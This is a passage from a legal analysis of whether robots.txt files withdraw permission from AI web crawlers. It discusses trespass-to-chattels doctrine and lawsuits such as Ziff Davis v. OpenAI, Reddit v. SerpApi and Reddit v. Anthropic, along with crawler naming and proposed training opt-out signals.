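Stein rejected the amendment as futile in his second opinion in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), dated 18 December. He reasoned that robots.txt stops a crawler only if its maker chooses to program it to read and follow the file. A password, by contrast, blocks access by default. In his view, reputable companies' practice of following robots.txt did not change the "precatory nature of the requests". Since the file did not control access, he did not have to decide whether reconfiguring GPTBot would have been circumvention.

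### Whether a sign has to stop anyone

The lawn comparison does website owners little harm in a trespass case, because a sign can withdraw permission without stopping anyone. The police in South Australia walked past Mr Cosenza's sign, and he still won damages.

Stein's example fits the land-law rule quite well. Someone who reads "keep off the grass" in a public park and crosses the lawn meets no obstacle, but has left the area they had permission to use. A Disallow line for a single directory is similar, because it leaves the rest of the site open.

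OpenAI won partly by describing robots.txt as a "communicative device". That description would help an owner in a trespass case, who has to show that a message reached the operator. The two sides would still disagree about what the message was, because OpenAI said the file communicates only "preferences".

The word "precatory" is therefore a bigger problem than the comparison to a lawn sign. Lawyers use it for language that expresses a wish but imposes no duty, such as "I hope my son will look after my sister" in a will. If robots.txt is a request and not a refusal, a crawler's operator can argue that it only declined a favour. Mashable's use of the word "suggestion" supports that argument, as does the phrase "requested to honor" in RFC 9309.

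However, Stein was explaining why robots.txt has no technical effect on a crawler that ignores it. He did not have to decide what a reasonable operator would think the site owner meant. It is hard to read "Disallow: /" under the name GPTBot as leaving OpenAI to choose whether to crawl the site.

The facts that Ziff Davis tried to add would also be much more useful in a trespass case than they were under section 1201. If reputable companies treat a Disallow line as an instruction to stay out, that is evidence of what the line means to the people who receive it. If OpenAI encouraged owners to use robots.txt to keep GPTBot out, it told them how to refuse. Similarly, if a salesman asks householders to put a red card in the window when they don't want him to call, he can't treat the card as a suggestion just because it has no words on it.

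OpenAI's public statements give this argument some support. Its memorandum quotes the company's claim to have "pioneered the use of web crawler permissions for AI", although the company then said these let publishers express their "preferences". The argument is weaker against an operator that has never promised to follow robots.txt. Ziff Davis hasn't proved its allegations, and on a trespass claim it would probably still have to show that GPTBot impaired its servers.

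### What scrapers can take from the ruling

Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, thinks the law remains unsettled. He found only 17 cases when he searched a legal database for mentions of robots.txt or robot exclusion. He considers the use of section 1201 against scraping an overreach, and he regrets that the ruling is based on that section's wording, because this leaves open when robots.txt can limit access to a website.

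He still thinks the ruling casts "a little doubt" on whether robots.txt can be a technological gate of the kind the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren*. He writes that if he were a scraper, he would cite the ruling to argue that robots.txt instructions are legally irrelevant.

Scrapers will probably make this argument, and it has some force under the CFAA. If only technical barriers count as gates, robots.txt doesn't count, because it doesn't stop anyone. But Goldman treats the CFAA and trespass to chattels together, and the argument is much weaker for trespass to chattels. In an ordinary trespass claim, the owner has to show a lack of consent, and a judge can accept everything Stein said about access control and still find that the owner did not consent.

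The ruling may also have some influence in Canada, where the publishers in *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*, an Ontario case, make a similar claim about robots.txt. Canada's rules on technological protection measures resemble the American ones, so Sookman thinks a court there could refer to the American decisions.

### When robots.txt did control access

Ziff Davis relied on an older case in which robots.txt had counted as an access control. Healthcare Advocates, a patient advocacy organisation, sued a competitor in June 2003. The competitor's law firm, Harding Earley, then looked up old versions of the organisation's website on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public library of saved web pages.

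The organisation had added a robots.txt file to its live site on 7 or 8 July. The Internet Archive's servers then checked for such a file whenever someone requested an archived page, and if they found one, they blocked all old copies of the site. On 9 and 14 July the servers malfunctioned and showed the firm pages they should have blocked. Healthcare Advocates sued the firm for what it called hacking.

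In *Healthcare Advocates, Inc. v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey* (2007), Judge Kelly held that the robots.txt file did control access to the archived copies in that situation, because when the system worked properly, nobody could see them unless Healthcare Advocates removed the file. Kelly warned against concluding that robots.txt always controls access, and Judge Stein distinguished the case on that ground. The file was as passive as Ziff Davis's, but the archive had agreed to follow it and blocked access to the copies.

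Healthcare Advocates still lost, because the firm had not circumvented anything. The firm's staff had requested pages with an ordinary browser, and the malfunctioning servers had supplied them. When some requests returned a message that the site's owner had blocked the page, they followed a link and tried others. Healthcare Advocates argued that the staff should have known they were not welcome to see any of the pages. Kelly considered that irrelevant, since "lack of permission is not circumvention under the DMCA".

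That sentence helps website owners, even though Kelly wrote it when ruling against one. If a person can lack permission without circumventing anything, then Stein's finding that OpenAI did not circumvent robots.txt doesn't show that OpenAI had permission.

Kelly also rejected a claim for trespass to chattels, for reasons unrelated to the robots.txt file. Healthcare Advocates had complained of interference with its archived content. Kelly held that this was in substance a copyright claim, so federal law preempted it. An owner who wants to argue trespass should therefore complain about the use of its server rather than the copying of its pages.

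### Barriers that work on crawlers

Two disputes over Google's search results involved a real barrier. SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. To block such searches, Google uses a system called SearchGuard, which sends code to the visitor's browser. Unlike robots.txt, SearchGuard requires a response, so the browser has to run the code and send back information about itself. An ordinary browser does this without the user noticing, but a program that sends searches on a massive scale usually can't.

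Google sued SerpApi under section 1201 on 19 December 2025, the day after Stein's second ruling. Chief Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the federal district court in northern California dismissed the complaint on 20 July 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, she permanently dismissed the claims over search results that contain no copyrighted material, but allowed Google to try again over results that contain some, such as licensed pictures.

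*Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that Google had not alleged it was acting with the authority of the material's copyright owners. She did not object that SearchGuard was too weak. The land rule is very different, because a landowner can bar visitors on their own authority. Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, not websites, so a site's operator can build a working barrier and still have no claim.

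Google's amended complaint relied on agreements with two unnamed companies and with Reddit, and on its own privacy policy. In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had quoted none of the agreements. SerpApi also said it would be odd for Google to need anyone's permission to block robots from its own site.

The judge dismissed Google's amended complaint against SerpApi on 9 November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she gave Google until 30 November to correct the complaint or lose the case permanently. It also notes that she did not rule SerpApi's scraping lawful.

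Reddit had more success in a New York lawsuit involving the same barrier. It sued SerpApi and Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity had used SerpApi's tool to take Reddit posts from Google's results. At the end of July 2026, Judge Engelmayer, who sits in the same court as Stein, let the main circumvention claims go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he distinguished the California ruling because Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorised access.

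SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access to posts that any human visitor could read. Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for visitors. So a page that is open to the public can still have an access control against crawlers. Ziff Davis's claim failed because its robots.txt files did not block crawlers, not because its articles were open to the public. A publisher that wants to use section 1201 would do better to make its server test visitors and block crawlers.

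Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity also argued it had only bought scraped data. Engelmayer thought it plausible that Perplexity had circumvented SearchGuard directly, since Reddit alleged that Perplexity had run the searches itself.

In its original complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that it had told Perplexity to stop, and that Perplexity's citations to Reddit then increased forty-fold. That demand would be central in a case about revoked permission. But it could not take the place of a technical barrier under section 1201, so Reddit had to rely on the one Google had built.

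## Reddit v. Anthropic (2025–2026): a pending trespass claim over AI crawling

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025, and its complaint includes a claim for trespass to chattels. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's crawlers copied its users' posts without permission to train Claude. Anthropic said it disagrees with the claims and will defend itself "vigorously", according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*.

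Reddit also sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It did not sue for copyright infringement, probably because users generally own the copyright in their posts.

### Permission with conditions

Reddit alleges that Anthropic "knowingly exceeded the permission granted by Reddit", so the claim depends first on what that permission covered. According to Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), which summarises the complaint, the site's user agreement prohibits crawling that does not follow robots.txt and scraping without Reddit's written consent. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping.

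On that reading, Reddit uses robots.txt to set the limits of a permission it has granted in writing, and a new Disallow line narrows that permission. RFC 9309 says its rules are not access authorization, but that then matters less because Reddit's own terms give the file that role.

The terms can limit Anthropic's permission only if Anthropic knew about them or had reason to. Reddit alleges that Anthropic accepted them each time it or its crawler visited. *Reddit Challenges Anthropic’s Scraping to Create Generative AI Models (Guest Blog Post)* (McCarthy, 2025) includes comments by law professor Eric Goldman, who had to search Reddit's home page for the link to the agreement and found it at the bottom of a column. Goldman thinks a link like that can't create a contract. Trespass doesn't require a contract, since an owner can limit a visitor's permission without the visitor's agreement, but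 a link that is hard to find is poor evidence that Anthropic had notice of the terms.

Crawling is also hard to separate from scraping, because a crawler copies every page it fetches. Perhaps the agreement lets search engines index the site but bars anyone from collecting its text for other purposes. Land law recognises limits of that kind. In *Jardines*, the implied permission to approach a front door did not allow police to bring a drug-sniffing dog there to search for evidence. But a request puts the same load on a server whatever its purpose, which makes it harder to attribute the harm to the part of the visit that exceeded the permission.

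Reddit says it also refused Anthropic permission in other ways. Before May 2024 its robots.txt file contained the sentence "Our robots.txt file is for search engines", which a person could understand but a crawler would skip. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic kept scraping after Reddit had confirmed to it directly that the scraping broke the user agreement and was unlawful. If Reddit can produce a clear message saying so, a court may not need to decide what robots.txt meant, just as Judge Whyte did not need to in *eBay*. That would depend largely on what the message said and when Reddit sent it.

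### The block list

In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive complained publicly about Anthropic, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's crawler had been blocked from Reddit since the middle of May and that the company had not added any Reddit addresses to it after that. Reddit alleges that this was false and that its logs show Anthropic's bots accessing the site more than 100,000 times in the following months.

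That figure covers "access or attempted access" that Reddit detected, according to *Reddit sues Anthropic over AI scraping that retained users’ deleted posts*, so it may include requests that Reddit's defences turned away, and it would miss visits that Reddit didn't notice. PPC Land points out that it is difficult to tell genuine ClaudeBot visits from those of impostors. Anthropic might also argue that its block list failed, which would make it harder for Reddit to show that the visits were deliberate.

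The spokesperson's statement is much better evidence about Anthropic's later visits than about its earlier crawling. It shows that from mid-May 2024 Anthropic knew its crawler should stay off Reddit, which is more than most site owners could prove about a crawler's operator. Reddit treats the statement as an admission that the earlier crawling was wrong, but that seems too strong, because a company might block a site out of courtesy or to avoid a dispute.

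Reddit also relies on a 2021 research paper in which Anthropic's researchers described training on Reddit comments. The paper supports the trespass claim less than the other claims, because a company can train on posts that somebody else collected without its own crawler ever accessing Reddit's servers.

### A promise to follow robots.txt

Goldman called Reddit's allegation that Anthropic knew it was exceeding its permission "threadbare", because Reddit gave no supporting facts in the trespass claim itself. Anthropic's public statements about robots.txt could supply some of those facts. 404 Media's *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit's Website a Million Times in a Day* quotes the company's advice that "opting out of being crawled by ClaudeBot requires modifying the robots.txt file".

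A company that gives this advice can't easily deny knowing that websites use robots.txt to refuse crawlers. Like OpenAI, it also can't easily say that a Disallow line is only a suggestion, or that the owner should have sent a letter instead.

The advice doesn't prove that ClaudeBot read Reddit's file on any particular day, but server logs might. A crawler that follows robots.txt has to request the file, and the request normally leaves a record. If the logs showed ClaudeBot downloading a file that disallowed a page and then fetching that page, Reddit would have evidence that the crawler received the refusal and went ahead anyway. If ClaudeBot never requested the file, Reddit could fall back on the *Restatement*'s "reason to know" test. A company that has promised to follow a file has a good reason to look at it, although a court might hesitate to require it to look.

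A company that has promised nothing can more easily deny knowledge than one that has broken a promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise a crawler's operator to say as little as possible. Courts can reduce this incentive to stay silent by looking at what the operator does as well as what it says. The Beijing court did this when it relied on Qihoo's use of its own robots.txt file.

Reddit uses the promise more directly in its unfair competition claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Reddit argues that Anthropic engaged in a fraudulent business practice by publicly claiming to honour "directives in robots.txt" while ignoring them on Reddit. Unlike trespass to chattels, this claim doesn't depend on harm to a server.

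### The harm alleged

Under *Hamidi*, Reddit has to show that the crawling damaged its servers or impaired their functioning. It alleges that Anthropic reduced the server capacity available to legitimate users, that large-scale scraping can slow the site down, and that the damage will grow if the conduct is "continued or replicated unchecked". The same theory of harm through replication supported eBay's injunction, and the *Hamidi* majority left that theory open.

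McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about scraping, thinks the allegations fall short of the *Hamidi* standard. Reddit did not say whether its capacity fell by 20% or by 0.00002%. The number of visits doesn't help Reddit's claim much either. If 100,000 requests were spread over 100 days, Reddit would have received 1,000 a day, or about one every minute and a half. Bidder's Edge made 100,000 requests to eBay in a single day. Reddit also has more than 100 million daily users.

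However, an average can conceal short bursts of heavier traffic. iFixit, a repair website, received a million hits in a day, or nearly 12 a second. Reddit's claim would look stronger if its logs showed crawler visits concentrated in a similar way, particularly if pages loaded more slowly at the same time.

Reddit's most concrete loss is the extra money it says it pays to content delivery networks, companies that keep copies of web pages on servers around the world. They charge by how much they deliver, so Reddit says that every unauthorised request costs it money. At one request every minute and a half, the extra cost is presumably small, but Reddit could calculate it. The harder problem, for Reddit as for any site owner who rents servers, is that the machines answering those requests may belong to the delivery company, so the extra cost may not count as harm to Reddit's own property.

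### Copyright by another name

Even if Reddit can show harm, federal copyright law may block some of its claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. A claim is not preempted if it requires an extra element that makes it different in nature from a copyright infringement claim.

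Section 301 would preempt a state law that let any website sue anyone who copied its posts, because that law would duplicate copyright. A claim that someone overloaded the website's server is different, because overloading a server and copying protected material can each happen without the other. The trespass claim in *Healthcare Advocates* failed because it was about archived pages, not servers.

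Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that copyright law completely preempted some of Reddit's claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) lists those claims as contract, unjust enrichment, interference with contract and parts of the unfair competition claim, but not trespass. According to Reddit, Anthropic acknowledged that copyright law does not preempt the trespass claim.

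Anthropic's argument about the other claims is serious. It called them "mere labels" that could not change what the lawsuit was about, Bloomberg Government reports in *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. In its earlier motion, Reddit had used the example of a bookshop to argue that whether a company may steal books is a separate question from whether it may train AI on books it acquired lawfully. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since a shop can't sell a book that has been stolen, whereas Reddit still has every post. But it shows why the way someone obtains a text can matter separately from what they do with it.

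Reddit also argued that copyright is a right against the whole world, while its user agreement binds only the people who accept it. That argument supports the contract claim but not the trespass claim, because everyone has a duty to leave other people's servers alone. To avoid preemption, the trespass claim needs a different extra element, and the obvious candidate is harm to the server. *Hamidi* already requires that harm, which makes the claim so hard to win.

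### The remand order

Judge Trina Thompson of the federal district court in northern California sent the case back to the state court in an order that took effect on 30 March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content is probably the kind of work copyright covers, but held that each claim arose from something besides copying, including "technical trespass and server impairment" and restrictions on how and why visitors could access the site.

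A remand order decides which court will hear a case and leaves the merits to that court. Some statements in Thompson's order still read as though Reddit had already won, such as her statement that the court "finds" Anthropic and Reddit contractually bound by the user agreement. As Rijo points out, these statements rest on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer had told her that Reddit's contract was only "an allegation of a bargain".

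The order is also weaker authority on preemption than it looks, because a company that moves a case to federal court has to show that it belongs there, and the judge must send it back if there is any doubt. Anthropic had not argued that the trespass claim was preempted. Four months later, Judge Engelmayer in New York dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against SerpApi and Perplexity as preempted, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). He was deciding whether those claims could continue, which required closer scrutiny than Thompson's decision about whether to send the case back.

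### X Corp. v. Bright Data

Anthropic had also cited *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which the social network X sued a company that scraped public posts and sold the data. Judge Alsup, who sat in the same federal court as Thompson, dismissed the whole complaint. He rejected the trespass claim because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping impaired its servers, and the claims about copying and selling posts because they conflicted with federal copyright law.

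Even if a state-law claim has an extra element and so survives section 301, conflict preemption bars it if it would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. X's users owned their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence, yet X wanted to decide who else could copy them. Alsup thought this would amount to a private copyright system. Much the same objection applies to Reddit, since it sells AI companies access to posts that its users wrote.

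Reddit replied that conflict preemption is only a defence, and that a defence can't move a case into federal court. This is a good argument for keeping the case in state court, but Anthropic can still raise the defence there.

Alsup's ruling creates a problem for any website that sues over crawling. Reddit could probably calculate its lost licence fees more easily than any strain on its servers, because Google and OpenAI have already licensed its content. But the more it relies on those fees, the more its lawsuit looks like an attempt to control copying. A trespass claim about server strain largely avoids that problem but requires Reddit to prove the strain.

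### Back in the state court

In June 2026 Anthropic filed a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. It argued that Reddit's claims rest on rights that are both "equivalent to" and "in conflict with" those in federal copyright law, which covers both express and conflict preemption, as MLex reports in *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Reddit had failed to allege necessary facts. It is unclear whether Anthropic now says that copyright law preempts the trespass claim too.

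Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Reddit argued that Anthropic had violated Reddit's privacy policies as well as copying posts. Reddit requires the companies it licenses to delete posts when users delete them, and it says it could not protect users in this way because Anthropic refused to sign a licence. In *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, Miller (2026) thought Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule. As of 26 September, according to Rijo, Anthropic had still not had to answer the allegations on the merits.

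The privacy argument may save Reddit's claim for interference with its contracts, but it does little for the trespass claim, since a deleted post that stays in a training set places no burden on Reddit's servers. Kahn could find that the trespass claim alleges too few facts, as Alsup found with X's, because California courts expect a complaint to state the essential facts and not just legal conclusions. At this stage Kahn must assume that the facts Reddit properly alleged are true. If he finds them too thin, he can let Reddit amend the complaint, and Reddit could then use its logs to show when the crawlers visited and how they affected the site.

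## Crawlers the file does not name

None of the trespass claims described so far turned on robots.txt alone, because the owner had usually sent a letter as well. The land rule still gives fairly clear answers for some of the programs that visit the news site in the earlier example, whose file read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

GPTBot is the easiest case because the first rule names it and covers every path. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI says that if a site disallows access in robots.txt, "crawling will stop immediately", so it would have difficulty arguing that the rule is only a suggestion. Once GPTBot has read the rule, it has no permission to fetch the site's pages unless OpenAI has permission from another source, such as a contract with the publisher.

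The line applies only to GPTBot, though, not to OpenAI as a company. OpenAI treats the setting for each of its crawlers as independent, so a site can refuse GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search features. Similarly, a shopkeeper can bar a firm's salesman but keep taking its deliveries. An owner who wants to exclude everything OpenAI runs has to name each program or write to the company.

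### A start-up's crawler

NewBot, the start-up's crawler, has no group of its own, so the "*" group applies to it. The ban on /archive/ is a posted notice to everyone, and it withdraws NewBot's permission for that directory if the start-up knew of it or had reason to know. NewBot keeps its implied licence for the rest of the site. The owner may have wanted to exclude every AI company, but a private wish doesn't withdraw permission under the objective test in the land cases.

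The owner could reply that the ban on GPTBot gave the start-up reason to know that AI companies were unwelcome. Suppose a householder's sign reads "No salesmen from Acme Windows". A salesman from a rival window company can probably guess that he is unwelcome too, but guessing this is different from having information that the householder has told him to stay away. The householder may have quarrelled with Acme in particular, just as a publisher may have singled out OpenAI because it is suing the company or has sold a licence to a competitor.

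Owners also name crawlers to let them in. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) checked six common paths on each of a random sample of start-ups' websites against the site's robots.txt file on 7 October 2026. Of the 569 sites with a usable result, 98 had a group that named GPTBot, but only 11 blocked it from any of the six paths, so at least 87 named GPTBot and allowed it on all six. Another 467 sites named no AI crawler. These companies mostly want to be found, and the researchers run a business that measures visibility in AI answers, so the figures can't be applied to news publishers.

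Owners who refuse AI crawlers tend to refuse the ones they have heard of. In the same sample, 18 sites blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, and 15 of them did so by name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) had found the same habit in an audit of the websites behind widely used training datasets, where owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'. Restrictions spread quickly between April 2023 and April 2024, from almost nothing to more than 5% of the text in those datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent and payment protocol. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of popular sites with rules for AI crawlers then grew more slowly, as Mehri and colleagues report, while a few sites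 began to invite such crawlers explicitly.

An owner who doesn't want to keep up with new names can turn the file round:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: Bingbot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Now NewBot has no permission anywhere on the site, and neither does any crawler launched later. This is close to Mr Cosenza's sign, which barred everyone without an express invitation. But a new search engine can't index the site until the owner adds it to the list, which may be why Judge Cote, in *Meltwater*, worried about pushing owners to turn crawlers away.

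### Names the visitor chooses

A landowner can write "no salesmen", which covers firms the owner has never heard of because it describes people by what they do. A group in robots.txt can address only crawlers with a particular name or all other crawlers. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) states that crawlers "set their own name".

Operators can also change a crawler's name. Search Engine Journal reports that before ClaudeBot, Anthropic used agents called Claude-Web and Anthropic-AI, which it has since retired. If a site's file disallows only the old names, no group applies to ClaudeBot by name, so it follows any rules in the "*" group. On land, an owner who had banned a haulage firm from the yard wouldn't have to repeat the ban when the firm repainted its lorries. Anthropic presumably knows which names its earlier crawlers used, so a court could find that it had reason to know the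 refusal was meant for it.

That argument weakens when a company replaces one crawler with several. Anthropic now runs separate crawlers for training, search and users' requests, and an owner who refused the old crawler may have objected to only one of these uses. The same question arises with OpenAI's crawlers. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a report on 11,100 landing pages by the web-scraping company Zyte, found that 8.4% disallowed GPTBot but only 4.3% disallowed ChatGPT-User, so at least 4.1% refused GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. Some of those pages' owners probably wanted ChatGPT to read their pages to users, and others had probably never heard of ChatGPT-User.

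A crawler can also easily use another crawler's name. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, mention an earlier study that attributed some of the apparent disobedience by AI bots to impostors. An owner who relies on the name alone may therefore sue the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the IP addresses their crawlers use, so an owner can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot came from OpenAI.

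### A program sent by a reader

ChatGPT-User opens a page because someone has asked ChatGPT a question. Visits by bots that fetch pages to help answer questions rose by about 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while crawling for training fell by about 15%, according to TollBit figures in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

Anthropic promises that Claude-User will follow robots.txt, but OpenAI and Google make no such promise for their equivalents. Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores the file. Google exempts the NotebookLM fetcher, which opens pages that users have chosen as sources, and Google-Agent, which can navigate websites and perform tasks. Anthropic makes its promise for three named robots and deals separately with Claude-Agent, a browser it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks for users.

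PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's documentation once presented robots.txt tags as applying to ChatGPT-User too, but that OpenAI later removed that wording. Some site owners may have written rules for ChatGPT-User relying on the old wording.

If the news site adds a group that names ChatGPT-User and disallows everything, the land rule points to the same answer as for GPTBot, whatever OpenAI's policy is. A visitor can't exempt himself from a sign by announcing in advance that such signs don't apply to him. It also matters little that a user wanted the page, since a sign that bars couriers applies to them no matter who sent them.

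OpenAI could argue that the user is the visitor, as the Ninth Circuit held under the CFAA for Perplexity's shopping agent. But ChatGPT-User's requests come from OpenAI's own servers, so it is easier to say that OpenAI visited at the user's request than that it didn't visit at all.

The original file is a harder case because it doesn't name ChatGPT-User. Read literally, its "*" group keeps every automated program without its own group out of /archive/. But the owner may have wanted to keep old articles out of search results, or to stop crawlers from downloading thousands at once, and might be happy for a reader's assistant to open one. Chief Judge Tymkovich required an unmistakable refusal for signs at a front door. A court that applied his test here would probably find that the rule had not withdrawn ChatGPT-User's permission, though a judge who shared Gorsuch's view might well find that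 it had.

Some owners have removed the doubt by naming these programs. Search Engine Journal reports that TollBit found 26% of North American sites disallowed Claude-User in the first half of 2026, and the same share disallowed Perplexity-User. In Europe, 9% disallowed Claude-User and 13% disallowed Perplexity-User. North American owners refused the two equally often, even though Claude-User's operator promises to follow such a rule and Perplexity-User's operator doesn't. This suggests that many owners either don't know the companies' policies or want to put their refusal on record anyway.

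### Whether anyone read the file

A crawler can fetch a news article without ever requesting robots.txt, in which case it has not received the refusal in any ordinary sense.

The owner's answer has to rest on custom. If an estate has posted its closures on a board by the main entrance for thirty years, a walker who knows about the board but climbs over the wall can't claim to have had no reason to know that a path was closed. Robots.txt has had a fixed address since 1994, and anyone who runs a large crawler knows what it is for. A company that publishes a product token for its crawler has practically admitted that it knows. The argument would be weaker against a student writing a first crawler, who may not know.

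Some operators seem not to check the file. Mehri and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), who varied the robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded how 130 bots that identified themselves behaved over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely requested the file.

A site owner has a stronger case against a bot that obeys a mild rule in robots.txt and then breaks a strict one than against a bot that never requests the file. The first bot's operator can hardly claim not to have received the refusal.

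*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publishers' properties that the company ScalePost tracked. Only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt, but that is still about 1.5 million requests, or 50,000 a day. With 50 properties, each would have received on average about 1,000 requests a day for its file. A crawler that keeps a copy needs to request the file only about once a day from each site, so the total is more than enough for dozens of crawlers to have complied, though some may never have requested it.

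OpenAI has made this easier to check in a site's logs. When GPTBot requests robots.txt, OpenAI may add a marker to the crawler's identifying text so that site owners can distinguish those requests from requests for pages. A log with the marker would have settled the argument over what Ziff Davis's graphs showed.

### A day's delay

A visitor whose permission is revoked gets a reasonable time to leave, which the sergeant in *Robson* needed because he had to walk to the gate. A crawler only has to stop making new requests, and each request is over in a fraction of a second. The 24 hours for which a crawler may rely on an old copy of the file are therefore not comparable to the visitor's time to leave.

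The delay is more like the time a message takes to arrive. The crawler's operator is in the position of the New Zealand officers who had not heard about Mr Z's email, and its permission continues because it doesn't yet know of the change. After a day it no longer has that excuse, because the standard advises against using older copies and the operator therefore has reason to know that its copy may be wrong. A company could not make a month's delay reasonable by choosing to check once a month, just as the minister in *Bellotti* could not make a week reasonable by putting it in a letter. OpenAI's practice is in line with the standard, since it warns owners that its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed file.

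An owner who wants to withdraw permission quickly can write to the crawler's operator. If the owner emails OpenAI at noon and one of its lawyers reads the message at 12:05, the company knows that permission has been withdrawn, even though GPTBot is still working from the old copy of robots.txt. Somebody then has to pass the instruction to the engineers who run the crawler. The time this takes resembles the reasonable time to leave that land law allows after a licence is revoked, and for a company of OpenAI's size it should probably be hours rather than weeks.

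### A rule about fetching and a rule about use

A Disallow line forbids fetching a page but not using it later, though some companies have extended robots.txt to cover later use as well. For example, no crawler uses the name Google-Extended, but an owner who disallows it restricts some uses of the site's pages in Google's AI models. Google's ordinary crawler, Googlebot, still visits the site as before.

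A permission limited by purpose, like the one in *Jardines*, is easy to apply to a crawler with only one purpose. If NewBot visits solely to collect training data, and the owner has made it clear that nobody may visit for that purpose, NewBot has no permission. The rule is much less clear when a single fetch serves two purposes. For example, when a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both training and search. If the owner then withdrew permission for training, it would be hard to say which earlier visits had become trespasses. The better answer is that none had, because a visit that was lawful at the time doesn't become unlawful when the visitor finds a new use for what it collected.

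A proposal from October 2026 would let owners address the use directly. In Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an Anthropic employee suggests a group that names a purpose in the place where a crawler's name would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The made-up name uses only characters that RFC 9309 permits, so older software will treat it as an unknown crawler and skip it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will follow the signal from 1 February 2027 and that Google intends to do so early that year. OpenAI promised support within "the coming months", and Anthropic has begun to introduce it. Meta has made no commitment, according to Abu-Fadel.

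If the news site added those two lines, the protocol would still allow NewBot to fetch everything outside /archive/. But its operator would find it much harder to claim it didn't know the owner objected to training, since the refusal would apply even if the owner had never heard of NewBot. This is the nearest robots.txt has come to a "no salesmen" sign. The lines would not affect ChatGPT-User, because the draft defines training as changing a generative model's learned parameters, and reading a page to answer a question doesn't change them.

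The more companies recognise the signal, the more it will count as notice. The draft has no official standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the IETF's AI Preferences group has adopted two other drafts, one that defines categories of use and one that attaches preferences to robots.txt. The group has made progress on defining training and search but is still arguing about other uses, such as retrieving pages for chatbots. Cooper thinks the new signal could become the standard in practice anyway if the four companies adopt it. A court could then hold a start-up to it as a matter of custom, though probably not in the first few months.

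The draft could also hurt some owners. Kessler (2026) reports in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the draft forbids companies to read a "*" group as a preference about training. A site that has blocked all crawlers from all its pages for years would therefore have expressed no preference about training. Its refusal to let crawlers fetch pages would stand, so the rule makes little difference to a trespass claim. But in a European copyright case, an AI company could cite the draft as evidence that an ordinary Disallow line doesn't "expressly" reserve text and data mining rights. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, objects that the draft treats training as permitted until an owner opts out.

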